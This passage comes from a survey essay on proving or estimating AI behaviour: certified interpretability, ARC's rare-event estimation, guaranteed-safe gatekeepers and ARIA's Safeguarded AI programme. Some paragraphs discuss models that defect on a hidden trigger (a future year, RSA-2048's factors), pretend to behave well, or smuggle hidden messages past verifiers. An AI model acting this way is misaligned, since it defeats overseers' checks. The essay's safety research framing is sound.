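A less ambitious goal is to prove that an interpretation holds throughout a small region. For instance, researchers often identify a circuit, a part of the network they think produces some behaviour. They test it by holding everything outside the circuit constant and checking on sample inputs whether the output stays about the same.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's for every input in a region, instead of checking only samples. They do this by running the circuit and the network side by side and applying α,β-CROWN. Their program removes components as long as this proof succeeds. On image classifiers, tiny changes to the input were enough to make circuits found by sampling disagree with the full network.

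*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2, an early language model. Earlier researchers had found that these heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences with a repeated name. For one head, they proved that the word with the most weight stays the same in all 60 sentences as long as none of the numbers representing the words changes by more than 0.0005. For the other head, they could prove this for only one sentence.

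This is a real refinement, because the two heads had seemed to do the same job. But the certified regions are tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even radii two to four times larger cover only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certificates don't extend to other sentences. The method is incomplete, so a failed proof doesn't show that a head is unstable. For deeper layers, part of the error bound comes from sampling with a safety factor, so those results are not strict proofs. A search over 450 cases found no counterexample to them.

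Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how larger changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, affect networks trained to stand in for part of a language model and describe its activity with readable features. In one example, the strongest features for a request about culturing a pathogen concerned pathogens. After a small rewording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture, so a safety auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

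In one such network attached to GPT-2, replacing a single word left only about eight or nine of the 20 strongest features unchanged in the least stable layer, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. A network attached to the newer model Gemma 2 2B was more stable, with about 15 features unchanged after replacing a word and about 10 after rephrasing the sentence.

This doesn't prove that the descriptions are wrong, because the language model itself may respond differently to the new wording. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the difference between each stand-in and the part of the model it describes. The bounds were larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds are not the only cause.

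Training the stand-in for verification cut the certified difference by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed the same. The verifier cannot yet propagate a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate region at each layer from the activations that reworded sentences produce there. As a result, their guarantees do not combine into a guarantee about the full model.

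### How complete an explanation can be

Compact proofs need an almost complete account of a model's mechanisms, and two laboratories have moved away from seeking one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team long aimed to understand networks fully but now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may miss problems that are visible in a model's internal activity. The team must also increasingly investigate why models misbehave.

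In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters without training a second network to describe them. Even if this is correct, a compact proof would still have to bound the combined effect of the remaining neurons and the small errors in the descriptions.

### Matching random sampling

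The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has chosen a different approach that requires neither proof nor human understanding. ARC aims to develop an algorithm that estimates a network's average behaviour from its weights, using an explanation that may be as large and unreadable as the network itself.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard for such estimates, the matching sampling principle. Let M(x) be a network's output for a random input x. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of Var(M(x))/N, where Var is the variance. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, with which an algorithm can achieve

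expected squared error ≤ Var(M(x))/N

in about the time that N runs take. An explanation could satisfy this for one question by simply containing the answer. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to do this well on average over many random questions about the network. A more practical version adds that a second algorithm can find the explanation during training, at about the cost of the training itself.

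The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning it must follow from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 tested inputs out of 2ⁿ. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm returns 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural basis for extrapolating from the tested inputs to the rest.

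The principle is a conjecture. ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### Low probability estimation

Sampling is least useful for rare events because ruling them out takes so many tests. Low probability estimation is an attempt to calculate the probability of such events from a network's internals. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Failures like this may almost never occur in tests but become common later.

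ARC illustrates the possible gain with a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. A developer could then train the model to lower the estimated probability, even if nobody has ever seen a catastrophe. But an unnoticed correlation between the conditions could make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude.

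The first experiments on language models were in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), which estimated how often a random input makes a transformer with one to four layers choose a particular token. ARC's approach did worse than importance sampling, a standard method that oversamples inputs likely to produce that token and then corrects for the oversampling.

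### Wide random networks

ARC has since had more success with networks whose weights are random. The example network shows the basic idea. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables instead of coordinates of a point in the unit square. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. The average of a ReLU with such an input is √2/√(2π), or about 0.564, so the network's average output is twice that, about 1.128. This formula is exact, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.012.

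In deeper layers, the inputs to the ReLUs are no longer exactly normally distributed. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore track cumulants in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Cumulants include the mean, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far a distribution is from normal. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. Including more terms takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

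For a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, they prove that the algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments also used ReLUs. In networks with 256 units per layer, the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

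The results for rare events are especially relevant to safety. In one test, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

These results hold on average over random weights, so they do not bound the error for any one network. Unlike a certificate, an estimate can be too low, and detecting this requires further evidence.

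### From random to trained networks

Training gives weights a structure that the algorithm does not account for. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only for random networks. They propose to separate trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but have not yet worked out how. An ARC researcher writing about the programme in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

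The account also explains why ARC wants to observe training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but a record of how its structure formed might still help.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the full plan can succeed. He points out that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training data. An explanation has to accept such facts as given. But if it may also accept as given that the model behaves well when asked, it could miss a model that only pretends to. Matolcsi sees no clear way to separate the two cases. He reports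 that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance of success.

In a 2026 reply below the post, an ARC researcher writes that the plan has changed and that ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. In chess, for example, ARC should be able to work out, without playing any games, how much losing a queen lowers a model's chance of winning. ARC would take only facts about outside data as given, starting with the simplest. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the claim that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

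This gives a clearer criterion, but the researcher acknowledges that it makes the first step harder. Nobody can test it properly until ARC can explain trained networks in simple settings such as games.

Matolcsi also objects in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that a model's weights may not reveal how properties of its inputs are correlated. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the three properties are independent, the probability of failure is 8 × 10⁻¹², but it could be higher because rude people may also be careless with the truth. That link is a fact about people rather than about the model. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that ARC must learn such facts from samples, and argues that this is safe because the outside world, unlike a model's weights, has not been optimised to fool anyone. But ARC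 has spent little time on this part of the plan.

A model could also fail only when its input contains a signal that no test distribution is likely to include. In an example that Matolcsi credits to ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, the model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would be negligible on any distribution that developers could construct today, and training to reduce it would have almost no effect. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this problem but has not proposed a solution.

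## The dispute over verifying open-ended behaviour, and one programme's record

All the methods so far try to prove or estimate something about the network itself. A different approach leaves the network unexamined and checks what it proposes to do before anyone acts on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of such methods with three components:

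- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI proposes tomorrow's schedule for the power stations on an electricity grid. The world model gives the possible ranges of demand and weather and describes how power flows through the lines. The specification limits the probability of overloading any line to one in a million. The operator uses the schedule if the verifier can prove that it meets this limit, and rejects it otherwise.

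The proof concerns one schedule, so it doesn't matter how large the network is or what prompt it received. Someone who manipulates the AI still can't get a schedule accepted unless it passes the check. The AI can write the proof itself, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people need to trust only that program, not the AI.

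The world model also allows specifications that refer to outcomes. Robustness, monotonicity and fairness all relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Dalrymple (2024) notes in *Safeguarded AI* that specifications of this kind can express adversarial robustness but not "any physical kind of safety". One of Dalrymple's examples of a specification that uses a world model requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The ACAS Xu properties did not refer to outcomes, so the aircraft could still collide even if all the properties held.

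Some versions still require a proof about a network. Dalrymple's plan included training a controller that a verifier could check for every starting condition in a stated family, which raises the difficulties described in the earlier sections. Another design, the black-box simplex architecture, avoids them by pairing an advanced controller with a simple, cautious backup. At each step, a program checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety if the advanced controller continued for another step or two. If not, the backup takes over. The check covers only a short period, but it requires a backup that works and a reliable prediction of the next few steps.

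### What the world model has to get right

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Small risks therefore add up with the number of steps, as in the long agent tasks discussed earlier.

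Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers Andrew Dickson, who doubts that anyone can build good enough models. Engineers verified only the internal behaviour of the onboard software of the Mars lander Perseverance. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. To prove that the landing would succeed, they would have needed a model of the physical process and detailed data about its starting conditions. Dickson expects guarantees to apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and only over short periods. If nobody can prove that a drone will never hurt anyone, it seems even less likely that anyone could prove that people will not lose control of an advanced AI.

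Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. Proving that a machine will not overheat requires an upper limit on its temperature, not an exact prediction. Limits on the starting conditions can then replace complete data. Bound propagation uses the same idea, and there too wider ranges are easier to justify but prove less.

A verifier calculates the ranges inside a network from weights that are known exactly, whereas the ranges in a model of a power grid or a human body come from measurements and scientific judgement, and no proof can establish that the real system will stay within them. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot. Its designers trained it in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could then beat most people. But as Ammann acknowledges, this simplification has no certified error bound.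 The example shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that it is accurate enough for a safety proof.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. A narrow set may leave out what somebody actually does, but widening it may make every useful plan fail the check.

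They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate enough world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's model might be accurate but not something people can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

Their more convincing argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A monitor can then compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a backup if they differ. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer and critic of the approach, objects in a comment below Ammann's reply that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it is wrong. Monitoring still can't prevent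 an accident if the accident is the first sign of an error.

### What to specify

Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a program that about a million developers use to test software on randomly generated inputs. Its users write down properties that should always hold and test the software against them, without first writing a full specification. Hatfield-Dodds values formal verification as one method among several but considers the weights of large models "completely intractable to reason about". In his view, using a world model moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

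Ammann largely agrees about the weights but answers that the approach does not seek guarantees about large models themselves. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, makes the same point in a comment. The AI can run any computation, but a gatekeeper program checks its proofs and lets a solution affect the world only if the proof is valid.

The two sides also disagree about machines that synthesise DNA. An earlier paper by Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed that such machines should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which he says would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that the machine would only have to refuse any sequence not on an approved list, which a biosafety board could draw up.

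That is a much more realistic specification, but the proof would show only that nobody can bypass the list. The safety of the sequences on it would depend on the board's judgement. Ammann suggests a more ambitious rule for viruses, which would model how each viral protein interacts with every protein on the surface of a human cell to check whether any could help the virus enter. She says the rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies. It would not address other kinds of harm, such as harm from toxin genes.

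Conversation is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The chatbot could instead be required never to give advice it believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler proxy for harm could fail when an AI optimises for it, and so could a bound relative to an oracle, as discussed in the section on generated text.

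Ammann concedes the point and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She sees better prospects for using it to manage electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, where there is enough scientific understanding.

Even a correct solution could contain a hidden message or another side effect that the specification does not mention. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This works for questions with a single answer, but most programs, designs and texts have many acceptable versions. For these, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI can convey through its choice of version. One commenter asks what share of economically valuable work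 would remain if AI were restricted to tasks with provably unique solutions, and nobody in the discussion gives an estimate.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary. The objection is fair for language models, since their open-ended use is outside the domains that Ammann considers suitable. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could still reduce the overall danger, for instance by making power and water systems harder for a rogue AI to attack. Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

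### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to provide one. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. In the original 2024 thesis, Dalrymple planned to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing the electricity grid or planning clinical trials. The demonstration had to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations, in an area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

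The most ambitious aim, a political one, was the scientific consensus Dalrymple hoped for: that countries and companies could restrict the most powerful AI to systems with quantitative guarantees and still benefit enough economically to make an agreement to do so attractive. In his simplified model, this required reaching safety within 15 years and gaining more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

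| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models and specifications, and a proof checker | Continued with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | AI that helps experts build models, and controllers that a verifier can check | Cancelled |
| Applications | Safeguarded AI in physical systems such as grids and supply chains | Early projects continued, but ARIA dropped the planned second call and moved the focus to cybersecurity |

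The cancelled part would have given £18 million to a single non-profit. ARIA had funded the first phase, in which up to five teams spent three and a half months writing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He thought it more likely than not that no team would win, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the necessary capabilities.

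ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for the change in applications. The programme originally planned to show that deploying AI through a gatekeeper is much less risky than deploying it as a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says rapid progress has since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

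Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, describes tools that large groups of AI agents could use to produce verified software, hardware and control systems. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall as a possible demonstration, to protect the connections that now run over the internet between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they build.

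This record is weak evidence about whether the original plan could have worked. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before the main work began, so nobody found out whether a provably safe controller could compete with an ordinary one. Some preparatory work for physical applications did go ahead, including one team's interviews with more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and its mathematical models of the processes they described. But the programme has not yet produced the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, and the 2026 thesis still treats convincing examples as a goal for the remaining time.

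The change of direction fits Dickson's argument in one respect, because software has an exact description that a verifier can work with and a supply chain does not. But ARIA's stated reasons were that cyberattacks are becoming more urgent and that software gives faster feedback. The thesis also keeps control systems, including some that contain neural networks, as a later goal.

The new plan changes the role of general-purpose AI. AI agents mainly write software and proofs, and the guarantees apply to what they produce. A verified firewall is safe to use even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it, as long as the specification is right, but the proof does not constrain what that AI does in its next task.

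### Was proof or specification the bottleneck?

Proof used to be a serious obstacle for conventional software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. The main proofs were about 165,000 lines long, and when the developers added one new feature, re-verifying the kernel took around a person-year.

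AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems, and the same ability helps with verifying software. Donaldson, whose current project has ARIA funding, considers the leading models of late 2025 a major advance over earlier ones. With their help, he completed a large proof in the proof language Lean without having used it before. A project like seL4 might therefore need far less human work today, and ARIA's new plan depends on that reduction.

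Making proofs easier to produce is less useful if the specification is wrong. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. They took 500 real problems from software projects, each with a known correct solution, and built a formal specification and a machine-checked proof for each. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to solve the problems under different conditions.

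About a quarter of the solutions that passed every test were still wrong for some inputs. The model solved 85.0% of the problems without a formal specification and 95.1% with a correct one, which eliminated about two thirds of the failures. When it had to write its own specification and prove that its solution satisfied it, it did no better than with no specification.

One of the problems concerns a plotting program that cut off part of a histogram. The correct specification requires that every data point lie inside the plotted area and that each edge of the area touch a point. Without the second condition, a program could draw an enormous, almost empty plot and still be proved correct against the specification. The most common kind of mistake that Ma and colleagues found was a specification like this, which covers only part of the required behaviour.

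Only 56% of the model's own specifications passed the audit. The reported failure rates were 51% for specifications of solved problems and 92% for those of unsolved problems. These figures cannot all describe the same set, because the two failure rates imply that more than half failed overall, while a 56% pass rate implies that 44% did. On either count, roughly half of the specifications were inadequate.

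Proof alone does not explain the improvement to 95.1%. Ma and colleagues wrote the correct specifications with access to the known solutions and the hidden tests, so the specifications may also have given the model a more precise description of what the user wanted. That suggests the model had lacked a precise statement of the goal, but for a new problem nobody has a known solution from which to write one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee can establish that a specification matches what somebody meant in ordinary language.

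Formal proof is also still difficult. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports very low success rates on a benchmark where models must also prove that their specification is equivalent to a reference version. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes writing specifications and the computation needed to check them as bottlenecks for large hardware designs.

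The answer therefore depends on the task. For an operating-system kernel or a firewall, experts can write a specification with effort, but verification was often impractical because the proofs took too much work. AI removes much of that work. For a chatbot or a general-purpose agent, the main obstacle was always that nobody could state precisely what safe behaviour is, and a better theorem prover doesn't change that. Dickson made this argument before the recent advances, and Ma and colleagues' results support it even for ordinary software.

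Ammann expects AI to help with specifications too, for example by finding surprising cases that a draft permits. Newer models may well write better specifications than the model Ma and colleagues tested. Somebody still has to decide whether a surprising case is acceptable, so the 2026 thesis devotes part of the programme to helping people examine specifications and assumptions.

Better provers may not help much in verifying the networks themselves. A statement about all inputs may be false, as it often was in the fairness experiments, or it may have no short proof for an AI to find.

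### Robustness proofs in standards and aviation

Rules for safety-critical products give robustness proofs a more limited role. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to select and apply formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. It covers only the network, so a manufacturer needs further evidence that the product containing it is safe.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency likewise treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence in its guidance on machine learning. A developer could use them to produce local certificates, which support the claim that small changes to the input do not destabilise a model's output. But the developer must also define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and assess the safety of the whole system. These further requirements address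 whether the certified inputs resemble those the aircraft will encounter and what happens if the network is wrong.
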